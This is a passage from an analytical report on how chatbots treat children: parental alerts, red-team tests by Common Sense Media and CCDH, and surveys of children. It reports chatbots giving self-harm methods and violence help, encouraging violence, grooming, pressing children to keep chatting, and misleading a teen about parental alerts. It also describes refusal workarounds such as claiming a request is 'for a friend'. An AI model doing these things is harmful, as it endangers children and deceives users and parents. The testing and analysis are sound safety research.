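Meta gives parents the most information about ordinary chats. *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that a parent sees broad topics, such as Health and Wellbeing, and can open them to see categories like fitness or mental health. A topic appears even if Meta AI declined to answer. The parent can't see the messages or the replies, and the teenager sees the same list, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. The categories are vague, because "mental health" could mean a psychology essay or a crisis.

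Meta added crisis alerts for parents in July 2026. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones. For now, a person checks every chat the system flags, and Meta alerts the parent if the teenager's intent is unclear. The alerts started in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised them worldwide by the end of the year. Meta gave no error rates, so the announcement doesn't show how often the alerts work.

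Character.AI relies mainly on its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s. Parental controls would add little, since the children still having such chats are presumably using accounts listed as belonging to adults.

### An hour of crisis messages and no alert

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's alerts as part of its wider assessment of the teen mode. Its testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage birth dates and no chat history, linked each one to a parent's account and left the settings alone. They then played four invented girls:

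- Amara, 14, is suicidal after a break-up and lives with an abusive father.
- Priya, 13, has harmed herself for years and wants to do worse.
- Vivian, 17, is restricting her food again after residential treatment for an eating disorder.
- Elise, 16, purges and hides it from her family.

Each conversation ran for a set time, which was an hour for two of the girls and between under five minutes and 45 minutes for the others. The testers made the danger explicit within the first few messages and kept it explicit. No parent account received an alert, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

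The testers did receive four alerts during their longer tests, which ran for weeks on other accounts.

| | Before the teen mode launched | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent from the account | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought called for crisis help | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days after the first crisis message | Within the hour, both times |

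Nobody would want a separate email for each message, so the result shouldn't be read as two alerts out of 541 chances. But the two alerts after the launch didn't give the time of the conversation, and the service didn't repeat either one, although the testers kept writing about the same dangers. A father who got the email on Friday couldn't tell whether his daughter had written the message that morning or the night before, or whether she had written more since.

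Common Sense Media contrasts this with its tests of AI mental-health apps made for teenagers, where similar messages led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. ChatGPT may not be able to match that speed, because it has far more conversations to check than a small specialist app, but the comparison makes a three-day delay hard to defend.

### The three-hour dispute

OpenAI objected to the timing of the tests. According to ABC News, it told Common Sense Media that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it publicly called the findings inaccurate.

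Common Sense Media checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute that ran the tests, adds in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that alerts also failed "well beyond that window".

Common Sense Media has not published how long each account was linked, so it is unclear how many were linked for long enough. If the true chance of an alert were 50%, two such accounts would both produce no alert a quarter of the time, so that result would prove very little. Eight would all produce no alert only once in 256 tries. Publishing the linking times could largely settle this part of the dispute.

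The delay is also a fault in itself. If a mother finds a worrying note in her daughter's room and links their accounts that evening, the alerts would not work during the hours when she is most afraid. The earlier help article didn't mention any delay. OpenAI added a warning after the tests, and the warning in the current version is that it may take "up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent.

A smaller problem with the eating-disorder conversations is their timing. OpenAI announced alerts for disordered eating on 18 August but didn't switch them on until 10 September, so any conversation as Vivian or Elise before then couldn't have triggered one. At least one conversation probably came later, because Common Sense Media published a screenshot dated 17 September from a linked free account for a 16-year-old.

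### Do alerts depend on an account's history?

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on weeks of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework might mention suicide for the first time without her parents getting an alert.

This suspicion is reasonable, but the tests can't confirm it. The accounts that produced alerts had a different history from those that didn't, but they were also paid rather than free and had probably been linked for much longer. Any of these differences could explain the result.

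The dates also don't fit the theory well. The self-harm alert after the launch came from a test on 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, so the account had only days of history rather than weeks, unless the testers had used it before.

Outsiders also see only whether an email arrives. If none does, the software may have missed the message, the flag may still be waiting in a queue, or a reviewer may have read the chat and dismissed it, perhaps guessing that a brand-new account with an immediate crisis belonged to a tester. Each of these failures needs a different remedy, and only OpenAI can tell which one occurred.

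A better test would link every account a week in advance and use the same payment plan for all of them. Testers would use half the accounts for homework that week and the other half for troubled conversations, then send the same crisis messages from every account. If only the accounts with troubled conversations produced alerts, their conversation history would be the likely reason.

The existing tests show only that ChatGPT can fail to send an alert after an hour of explicit messages about suicide or self-harm. That still means parents can't assume their child is fine because they haven't received an alert.

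### Ways round the controls

The other controls are easier to test, and several of them depend on the child's cooperation. Quiet Hours lock the teenager out of ChatGPT, but they follow the clock on the teenager's device. Common Sense Media found that changing the device's time zone gets around them. OpenAI could fix this by enforcing the parent's schedule on its servers.

Study Hours are weaker still. ChatGPT turns on the tutoring mode by adding a tag to the start of the teenager's message, and the teenager can delete the tag. Even with the tag in place, ChatGPT offered a button to show the answer in 43% of the homework tests on a 13-year-old's account. OpenAI's help article accurately describes Study Hours as a choice of how new chats start, but a parent who sets them for 4 to 6 p.m. probably expects more than that.

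The teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent when this happens, but the alerts and the parent's settings stop immediately. A second, unlinked account is harder for the parent to notice, because OpenAI sends no message about it. When the teenager turns 18, OpenAI removes the controls and notifies them both.

The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit that works with technology companies, tested OpenAI's controls with a simulated teen account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* found that some safeguards worked as intended, but raised concerns about age checks, delayed enforcement, risky content and in-chat purchases. The finding on delays fits OpenAI's warning that a changed setting may apply only to new conversations, so a feature that a parent turns off because of a worrying chat may stay on in that chat. OpenAI says it joined the institute in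 2026, which is relevant to reading the institute's later work on ChatGPT.

### How many families use the controls

OpenAI hasn't published how many teenagers have linked accounts. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, listed this among their open questions on the day the teen mode launched. They also argue, pointing to social media in particular, that most families get little benefit from parental controls, because many parents find them confusing or never set them up.

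Meta reported in April 2026 that the number of US teenagers supervised through its parental controls had more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the total. The supervised share of teenagers could have risen from 1% to a little over 2%, or from 20% to over 40%.

The missing number matters as much as the quality of the alerts. Suppose 10,000 teenagers write to a chatbot in a crisis, one in ten has a linked parent, and the alerts work half the time. Then 500 parents hear about it. Perfect alerts would raise that to 1,000, and the other 9,000 parents would still hear nothing. (These figures are invented.)

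Some parents can't link accounts because they don't know their child has one. In the Australian survey described earlier, 85% of the parents whose child had used an AI assistant knew about it, but the other 15% may not have. Gemini avoids this problem for children under 13 who give their real age, because they can't start without a parent. OpenAI could do the same for teenagers by requiring a link, as Common Sense Media suggests, but some teenagers would then lie about their age, and those with a neglectful parent would lose access.

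### Alerts and teenagers' privacy

Neither OpenAI nor Meta shows parents the text of their children's chats, and critics disagree about whether parents get too little information or too much.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI objects that the company markets the ability to keep children's conversations hidden and gives parents no way to request access, according to *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, an announcement by the state's outside lawyers, Keller Postman.

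In *Parents Can Now See What Their Kids Are Asking Meta AI About*, a repost of a press article, the scholar Ardath Whynacht warns that Meta's topic lists shift responsibility for moderation onto parents and could give abusive parents a surveillance tool.

Larry Magid, who heads the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. Meta published this view as an endorsement in its own announcement, so it is hardly independent. The distinction is still a good one, because a parent has a much stronger claim to know that a daughter is suicidal than to know that she asked about a crush.

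Alerts may also make teenagers stop confiding in the chatbot. A boy who knows that his mother may get an email could keep his thoughts to himself, and then neither the chatbot nor his mother could help him. None of the companies has published evidence on how often this happens. If alerts are also unreliable, they serve families poorly, because cautious teenagers go silent and the parents of the others may still hear nothing.

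Teenagers should at least know when their parents may be alerted. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were on for that account. This may be literally true, since OpenAI's staff decide whether to send an alert, but a girl who relied on it would feel betrayed if her parents then got an email. ChatGPT should tell teenagers that OpenAI may alert a parent if they seem to be in serious danger.

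An alert can also put a child in danger. Amara, whose mother is dead, tells ChatGPT that she is afraid of what her father would do if he found out. He would presumably be the linked parent. Common Sense Media counts the missing alert as a failure, but for a real girl in Amara's position, an email to her father might have been worse than no alert.

A reviewer who read the conversation could notice that the parent seems to be part of the danger, but could alert nobody else, because ChatGPT allows only one linked parent or guardian. Adults, by contrast, can pick their own trusted contact. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult for such cases, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. Some teenagers would name someone unhelpful, but that seems a smaller risk than alerting an abuser.

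### Oregon's lawsuit over what OpenAI told parents

On 17 November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, accusing the company of breaking the state's consumer protection law by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing it was not. In the state's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield accuses OpenAI of "putting profits ahead of children's safety".

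Oregon alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm that a parent has agreed to a teenager's use of ChatGPT, although its terms require this, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). It also alleges that the teen mode did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health. Rayfield said no particular incident in Oregon had led to the suit. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October.

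OpenAI did not immediately comment on Oregon's suit. After the October lawsuits, it had promised to keep working with experts and build further safeguards, and had pointed to its existing parental controls, break reminders and protections for minors. In its reply to Florida, quoted by the California television station KEYT, OpenAI listed "giving parents tools to monitor their kids' use of AI" among its safety measures.

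Oregon's claim about the alerts is hard to judge without knowing what the young user wrote and how long the accounts had been linked. OpenAI promises alerts only for serious concerns, so a general question about eating disorders shouldn't trigger one. The warnings about the limits of alerts in its help article will also help its defence.

But parents may form their expectations from the advertising and never read the help article. The word "monitor" in OpenAI's reply to Florida suggests more than the controls provide, since, according to the help article, parents can't monitor a teenager's conversations. A parent who linked accounts in August could also have read all of OpenAI's instructions without learning that, because of the waiting period, the alerts might not work that evening.

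## How often harmful replies still reach children

In tests where adults pose as children, between 41% and 82% of ChatGPT's replies have been harmful. When researchers survey children, about 4% of those who use chatbots say one has ever suggested it was okay to do something bad for their body. Both figures can be true because the tests measure how chatbots respond when a child asks for something dangerous, while the surveys measure how many of all the children who use chatbots remember a harmful reply.

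### How a test with a simulated child account works

Suppose a research group wants to know how often a chatbot helps a 13-year-old girl to starve herself. It might proceed like this:

1. The researchers invent a girl, with an age, a problem and perhaps a family, and open an account with her date of birth.
2. They write prompts that she might send, such as a request for an extreme diet.
3. They type the prompts into the app or use software to send them straight to the model.
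4. They repeat each prompt, because the same message can get different replies.
5. They judge each reply under a written rule for what counts as harmful.
6. They divide the number of harmful replies by the total number of replies.

The meaning of a test result depends largely on the choice of prompts. If every prompt asks for something dangerous, a rate of 50% means half of those requests got a harmful reply, but it doesn't show how often children make such requests. Adding a thousand homework questions would push the rate close to zero without making the chatbot safer.

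Repeating prompts during testing matters because a child can also ask more than once. If a prompt gets a harmful reply one time in ten, a tester who sends it once probably won't see one. A child who sends it five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, if the replies are independent.

The scoring rule can change the result just as much. The table shows ten invented replies to a request for an extreme diet, scored under three possible rules.

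| What the reply contains | Replies | Strict rule | Middle rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 4 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| General facts about fasting, with a warning | 2 | Harmful | Safe | Safe |
| A diet plan and a helpline number | 3 | Harmful | Harmful | Safe |
| A diet plan and nothing else | 1 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Share counted as harmful | | 60% | 40% | 10% |

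The middle rule seems the most sensible, because a helpline number doesn't make a diet plan safe. But the same ten replies could give a figure of 60% under one rule and 10% under another, so a test is hard to interpret unless the testers publish their rule and some scored examples.

Finally, test results depend on how the prompts reach the model. Developers can send text to a company's model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. This is much faster than typing into an app, but it skips most of the guardrails described in this report. A prompt sent to OpenAI's model this way doesn't pass through ChatGPT's teen mode, age prediction or parental alerts, so the result may make the app look more dangerous than it is. It could also make the app look safer than it is, since single prompts don't reproduce a conversation that goes on for weeks.

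### ChatGPT's replies to invented teenagers

The best-known test of this type is *Fake Friend* (2025) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the advocacy group that later tested OpenAI's report form. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds. Bridget asked about self-harm and suicide, Sophie about eating disorders, and Brad about drugs and alcohol. The researchers fixed 20 prompts for each of them in advance, according to Vilcarino (2025) in *Education Week*.

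All three teenagers got dangerous advice within minutes. To measure how often this happened, the researchers ran each prompt 20 more times through the API, according to *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). The 60 prompts, 20 per teenager, produced 1,200 replies, and CCDH judged 638 of them (53%) harmful. Sophie's prompts about eating disorders had the highest rate of harmful replies, 66%, according to *Fake friend*, Altiorem's summary of the report, which leaves a rate of about 47% for the other two topics combined.

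Of the harmful replies, 47% also suggested what to ask next, and some of these suggestions encouraged the teenager to go further into the harmful subject. A search engine can also lead a girl to a dangerous diet, but it doesn't usually offer to adapt the diet to her weight.

The researchers often got around ChatGPT's refusals by saying that the request was for a friend or a presentation. PBS reported that ChatGPT also frequently gave useful information, such as a crisis hotline. Some replies may therefore have combined dangerous details with good advice, as in the third row of the table above.

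The 1,200 replies came from only 60 prompts, which makes them weaker evidence than replies to 1,200 unrelated prompts would be. With 1,200 unrelated prompts, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If ChatGPT treated each prompt the same way every time, the test would in effect have only 60 results and a margin of about 13 points. Even the wider margin would be valid only for a random sample of prompts, and CCDH wrote these to explore three dangerous subjects.

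The 53% figure also comes from a test of an older product. When CCDH ran the test, OpenAI had not yet introduced parental controls or age prediction, and it would not launch its current teen mode for another year.

Newer models don't always do better on such tests. In October 2025, CCDH reported that GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful replies than GPT-4o, the model it replaced (MLex, *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says*, 2025). CCDH blamed OpenAI's move from refusals to "safe completion", the training described earlier, which rewards answering the safe part of a question. Safe completion also makes tests harder to score, because fewer replies are plain refusals and more mix good and bad content.

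CCDH published its next major test of ChatGPT in November 2026, after OpenAI had launched the teen mode. In the report, *Safety Not Found*, it judged 41% of the replies to simulated children harmful, and 82% when the researchers used simple workarounds. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives these figures, but calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm. The harmful replies included ways to self-harm and a farewell letter for an invented 13-year-old. As in Common Sense Media's test, parental alerts mostly failed to arrive.

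The fall from 53% to 41% may be progress, but the announcement doesn't state how many replies CCDH scored or which rule it used, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. Easier prompts or a more lenient rule could produce the same fall.

The rise to 82% is more informative because it comes from a single test. Suppose the researchers started with 100 prompts, got 41 harmful replies, and reworded the other 59 prompts. To reach 82, they would need harmful replies to 41 of those 59, or about 69%. If CCDH calculated its figure this way, rewording worked on most of the prompts that ChatGPT had first answered safely. That is a serious weakness, since a teenager who wants an answer has no reason to stop after one refusal.

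These results are worse than those from Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT generally withheld self-harm methods and restrictive diets, although other protections failed. The two groups wrote different prompts and may have defined harmful replies differently. Their results are compatible if ChatGPT usually handles direct requests well but complies with disguised ones. One group could test this by running its prompts under the other's scoring rule, which would take little work.

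### Differences between products

CCDH's largest comparison of products concerned violence. Working with CNN, its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots with 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. The researchers first hinted at what the boys were planning, for example through racist remarks or hostility to women, and then asked about targets and weapons. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they set up accounts in the United States and Ireland.

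About 75% of the 720 replies gave some assistance and about 12% discouraged the user, but the chatbots differed greatly. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of replies and Meta AI in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76%. According to *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that copies the report's main findings, Claude refused to assist in 68% of replies and Snapchat's My AI in 54%.

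If every chatbot gave the same number of replies, each gave 72, or four per scenario. Claude's 76% would then be about 55 of the roughly 86 replies that discouraged violence in the whole test. The other nine chatbots together would have discouraged it in only about 5% of their replies. Because Claude usually discouraged violence, the low average doesn't show a limit of current technology, and the other chatbots could presumably have done much better.

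Claude discouraged violence more often than it refused to help, so at least a few replies must have discouraged violence without refusing. A test that counted only discouragement would score those replies as successes.

Each product gave 72 replies, so a small difference between two products could be chance. Claude and My AI, for example, differ by about ten refusals. The gap between Claude and Perplexity is far too large to be chance. Gizmodo found the results eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigor, which is a reasonable judgement of a test with 18 scenarios.

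The results for Claude and Character.AI also apply less to real 13-year-olds. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18, and Character.AI was closing open-ended chats to minors during the test. A child who gives their real date of birth shouldn't reach either chatbot, though earlier sections explain why many children might.

Character.AI was the only chatbot in the test that explicitly encouraged violence, which it did in seven cases. ChatGPT might give a boy a map of a school without reacting to his hints, but a companion playing a character can join in with his plan. A standard safety test for assistants, which checks whether the model reveals dangerous information, could easily miss this kind of encouragement.

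Tests of companion apps need longer conversations and a broader definition of harm. ParentsTogether Action, an American parents' group, and the Heat Initiative, a child-safety organisation, tested Character.AI this way and published the results in September 2025. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters and recorded 669 harmful interactions. Of these, 296 involved grooming and sexual exploitation, the largest category. Other categories included emotional manipulation and encouragement to harm oneself or others.

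This works out at one harmful interaction every four and a half minutes, but a rate per hour can't be compared with CCDH's rate per reply. If the testers received two replies a minute (an invented figure), the 669 harmful interactions would be about 11% of 6,000 replies. That is much lower than ChatGPT's 53%, but a child who spends an evening with such a character would still see dozens of harmful messages. The hourly rate is more useful for a service that children use for hours.

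The test covered only 50 characters, a tiny part of Character.AI's catalogue, so it can't show how an average character behaves. It also describes the service as it was before the company closed open-ended chats to minors, though it remains relevant to children who get past the age check and to similar apps with weaker safeguards. Of the four companion services eSafety questioned about the same period, only Character.AI directed users to support when their prompts mentioned self-harm.

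Harmful replies also reach younger children through AI toys. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published in November 2025. A teddy bear called Kumma, which used an OpenAI model, told testers where to find dangerous household objects and discussed explicit sexual topics. The toys' safeguards generally worked better in short exchanges than in longer conversations. After the report, Kumma's maker suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models.

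PIRG's test gives examples rather than a rate, so it can't show how often a toy would do this to a four-year-old. A child that age is also unlikely to ask about sex the way an adult tester would. But the case makes tests that use the API more relevant to children, because a toy company that connects a bear to the model bypasses ChatGPT's own protections, just as those tests do. The child's only safeguards are then the model's training and whatever the toy company has added.

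### What the companies object to

OpenAI has called CCDH's testing "flawed and misleading". After the violence test, several chatbot makers said they had improved their safeguards since the researchers collected the replies. After *Fake Friend*, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact a mental-health professional or someone they trust.

Critics are right that CCDH's 53% figure comes from the API and so doesn't measure the ChatGPT app. That criticism doesn't apply to the conversations CCDH held before the count, in which its three invented teenagers also got dangerous advice, or to Common Sense Media's tests, which used linked teenage accounts.

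The testers' prompts imitate the small number of conversations in which a child might come to harm, which are the ones guardrails exist for. A company can also fairly object that these prompts are unlike most of what teenagers write, since the overwhelming majority of chats are probably about homework, games or other harmless things. But guardrails that often fail in dangerous conversations are inadequate even if those conversations are rare.

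A company's claim that its product has improved since a test is harder to assess. The claim is often true, because companies update their models every few months and tests take time to publish. But a company can say this after any test, and it usually does not share results from running the same prompts again. Independent testers could help check the claim by keeping some prompts secret and rerunning them after each major update. If they published all their prompts, a company might train its model to pass those prompts in particular.

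People also disagree about whether to count a reply as a failure when it only gives information that anyone can find. CCDH has a good case for doing so when a chatbot provides a campus map to a user who has just expressed an interest in school violence. The school may publish the map itself, so the chatbot adds little to what a search would turn up, but a receptionist who heard the same remark still wouldn't hand one over.

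CCDH has an interest in striking results because it campaigns for tighter regulation and its research is being used in lawsuits. OpenAI has an even larger interest in reassuring results. Evidence that neither side can select would best answer the objections. OpenAI could let independent researchers score a random sample of teenagers' conversations, with names removed, and publish the share that contained a harmful reply. The company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), and future editions would be a good place to include this figure.

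### What children report

The Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues comes closest to measuring exposure among ordinary children. The researchers asked the 1,539 children who had used an assistant or companion whether a chatbot had ever done certain things.

| What the chatbot did | Share of child users |
|---|---|
| Tried to make them keep talking | 8% |
| Suggested that only it really understood them | 5% |
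| Suggested that something bad for their body was okay | 4% |
| Suggested that hurting or upsetting someone else was okay | 4% |
| Called them names or said mean things to them | 4% |
| Shared a nude image or video | 4% |
| Chatted about kissing or sex (asked of teenagers only) | 4% |
| Asked for something that made them uncomfortable or unsafe | 3% |
| Shared a sexual image or video (asked of teenagers only) | 3% |

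Nine percent of the child users had seen a chatbot express mean, offensive or unfair ideas about a group of people, and 20% had experienced at least one of the harmful or inappropriate interactions in the survey. That would be about 400,000 of the roughly two million Australian children who have used these services. Many of them had experienced more than one kind, since the percentages for the separate categories add up to nearly twice the overall figure.

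The most common complaint was about controlling behaviour, such as a chatbot trying to keep the child talking or implying that the child wouldn't be okay without it. In total, 13% of users had experienced at least one type of this behaviour. CCDH's tests focus on dangerous information and would mostly not detect it, although the follow-up suggestions in *Fake Friend* may have a similar effect on a child who wants to stop.

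Companion apps can't account for most of these experiences. Only 8% of all the children had ever used a companion, which is about 10% of those who had used any chatbot. Even if every companion user had a harmful interaction, they would be only half of the 20% of child users who had one. The rest, at least 10% of child users, must have had theirs on an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, unless children hid their companion use from the researchers. A parent who blocks only companion apps would therefore fail to prevent many of these interactions.

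Among gay, bisexual and other sexually diverse teenagers, 31% had experienced a harmful interaction, compared with 16% of straight teenagers. The first figure comes from only 86 teenagers and could easily be off by ten points, but the researchers found the difference statistically significant. Sexually diverse teenagers also used companions more and were more likely to share secrets with a chatbot, which creates more opportunities for harmful replies. The rates were similar across age groups, so younger children did not seem better protected.

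As mentioned earlier, a chatbot had at some time made 47% of child users feel something negative, but that figure isn't a rate of harm. The most common negative feeling was confusion (36%), which any difficult maths explanation could cause, followed by annoyance, frustration or anger (26%). Smaller shares had felt worried or anxious (20%), hopeless (15%), or unsafe or uncomfortable (14%). Far more children, 85%, had felt something positive, such as informed or reassured. Positive feelings don't prove that replies are safe, because a girl may feel reassured by a reply that approves of her skipping lunch.

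The survey could understate exposure, as user reports do, because such a girl may not recognise that the reply was bad for her. She would also have to remember it months later and be willing to disclose it. Other answers could overstate it. For example, a boy refused help with a prank may have ticked "tried to boss you around". The survey also did not ask whether children had requested the nude images or sexual chats, which the researchers note may sometimes be part of normal teenage sexual curiosity.

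Other surveys mostly measure how children use chatbots rather than how chatbots affect them. Netsafe (2026), New Zealand's online safety organisation, surveyed 1,202 young people and found that 30% had used AI for advice or emotional support. It also cites British research in which 38% of therapists said their teenage clients sought mental-health support from AI, with some getting inaccurate or harmful advice. The Netsafe figure suggests how many young people might raise a sensitive subject with a chatbot. The British figure comes from therapists, who see young people already in difficulty.

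eSafety found that 7 in 10 Australian children aged 10 to 15 had come across content associated with harm online, and three-quarters of those children said the latest case was on social media. Compared with the 20% for chatbots, this suggests that social media still exposes more children to harmful material. But the social media survey covered content such as fight videos and dangerous challenges, which children rarely see in a chatbot, and it did not cover anything like a chatbot claiming to be the only one who understands them.

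Definitions can make an even larger difference. *Fake Friend* cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, compared with the Australian figure of 8% for children aged 10 to 17. Most of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted as a companion, though American teenagers may also use companions more.

### How test results and survey results fit together

An example with invented numbers shows how the tests and the survey can both be right. If 10% of children ask a chatbot for harmful content and 40% of those get it, a tester who imitates the children who ask would find a failure rate of 40%, while a survey of all children would find that 4% had been exposed.

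Children can ask more than once. If 10% of children each asked three times, and each reply had an independent 40% chance of being harmful, 78% of those who asked would get at least one harmful reply, which is nearly 8% of all children. A survey finding that 4% of children had received a harmful reply could therefore reflect a small group that asks often or a larger group that asks once, so nobody can calculate a chatbot's failure rate from that figure alone.

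Some children also get harmful replies without asking for them. Suppose each of the other children has 200 ordinary exchanges with a chatbot, and 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful.

| Group | Children | Chance of at least one harmful reply | Children exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once for harmful content | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Never ask for it | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| All children | 1,000 | 5.8% | 58 |

Nearly a third of the exposed children in this example never asked for anything harmful, although the chatbot almost always answered ordinary messages safely. A test of only dangerous requests would miss this group. Testers would need to send many thousands of ordinary messages to find it, or a company would have to check a random sample of real ones.

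The test results are more useful than the surveys to the parents of a girl recovering from an eating disorder, because she is much more likely than the average child to ask the questions that the testers asked. Her risk could be high even if the figure for all children is low, since the exposed children may mostly be those who were already unwell. A regulator estimating how many children need help should start from the surveys.

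### From exposure to injury

Tests and surveys don't measure how many children chatbots have injured. The testers are adults who don't follow the diet advice they receive. In the survey, the 4% of children who said a chatbot had told them that something bad for their body was okay include some who ignored or laughed at the advice and perhaps some who acted on it.

Measuring exposure can also overstate the damage a chatbot does. A boy who gets a dangerous answer might have found the same information through a search engine, so a researcher would have to know what he would have done without the chatbot to know what it changed. On the other hand, some harm may come from replies that no scoring rule would count as harmful. For example, hundreds of kind messages from a chatbot can leave a lonely child with less time and less reason to see her friends.

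A before-and-after study would be a first step. Australia is well placed to run one because the eSafety survey ended on 4 March 2026, five days before the new codes for AI services took effect. Researchers could repeat the survey's questions to see whether fewer children reported harmful advice or sexual chats. They could also begin to track injuries by adding questions about sleep, eating and self-harm, and asking them again later.

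Such a comparison needs a second group, since models and children's habits are changing everywhere. Suppose the share of children who report harmful advice falls from 6% to 4% in Australia, and from 6% to 5% in a similar country without such rules. Better models could explain the 1-point fall in the other country, so the Australian codes might explain only about 1 point of Australia's fall, half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest.

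A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. Researchers can't ethically assign children to receive harmful replies, but a company could test a new protection by giving it first to a randomly chosen half of its teenage accounts. The protection might be a follow-up question that the chatbot asks before it offers a hotline number. Because the groups are chosen at random, a later difference between them would very probably come from the protection.

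Severe injuries are rare, which makes it hard to test whether a safety feature prevents them. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 teenagers who use a service is treated in hospital for self-harm each year, and that a new feature would prevent a fifth of these cases. A trial would need about 350,000 teenagers in each group to detect the difference reliably. Few universities could recruit that many, though a service the size of ChatGPT probably could. Linking accounts to hospital records would also require consent and strict privacy rules.

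Researchers could get an answer much sooner by measuring something more common. If the new feature raised the share of distressed teenagers who told an adult from 30% to 35%, about 1,400 teenagers in each group would be enough to detect the change. Telling an adult is a less direct measure of safety than avoiding injury, but a more direct one than whether a reply contained a hotline number. Children can also answer questions about it. In the Australian survey, 63% of the children who had felt bad because of a chatbot said they had talked to a real person about it at least some of the time.
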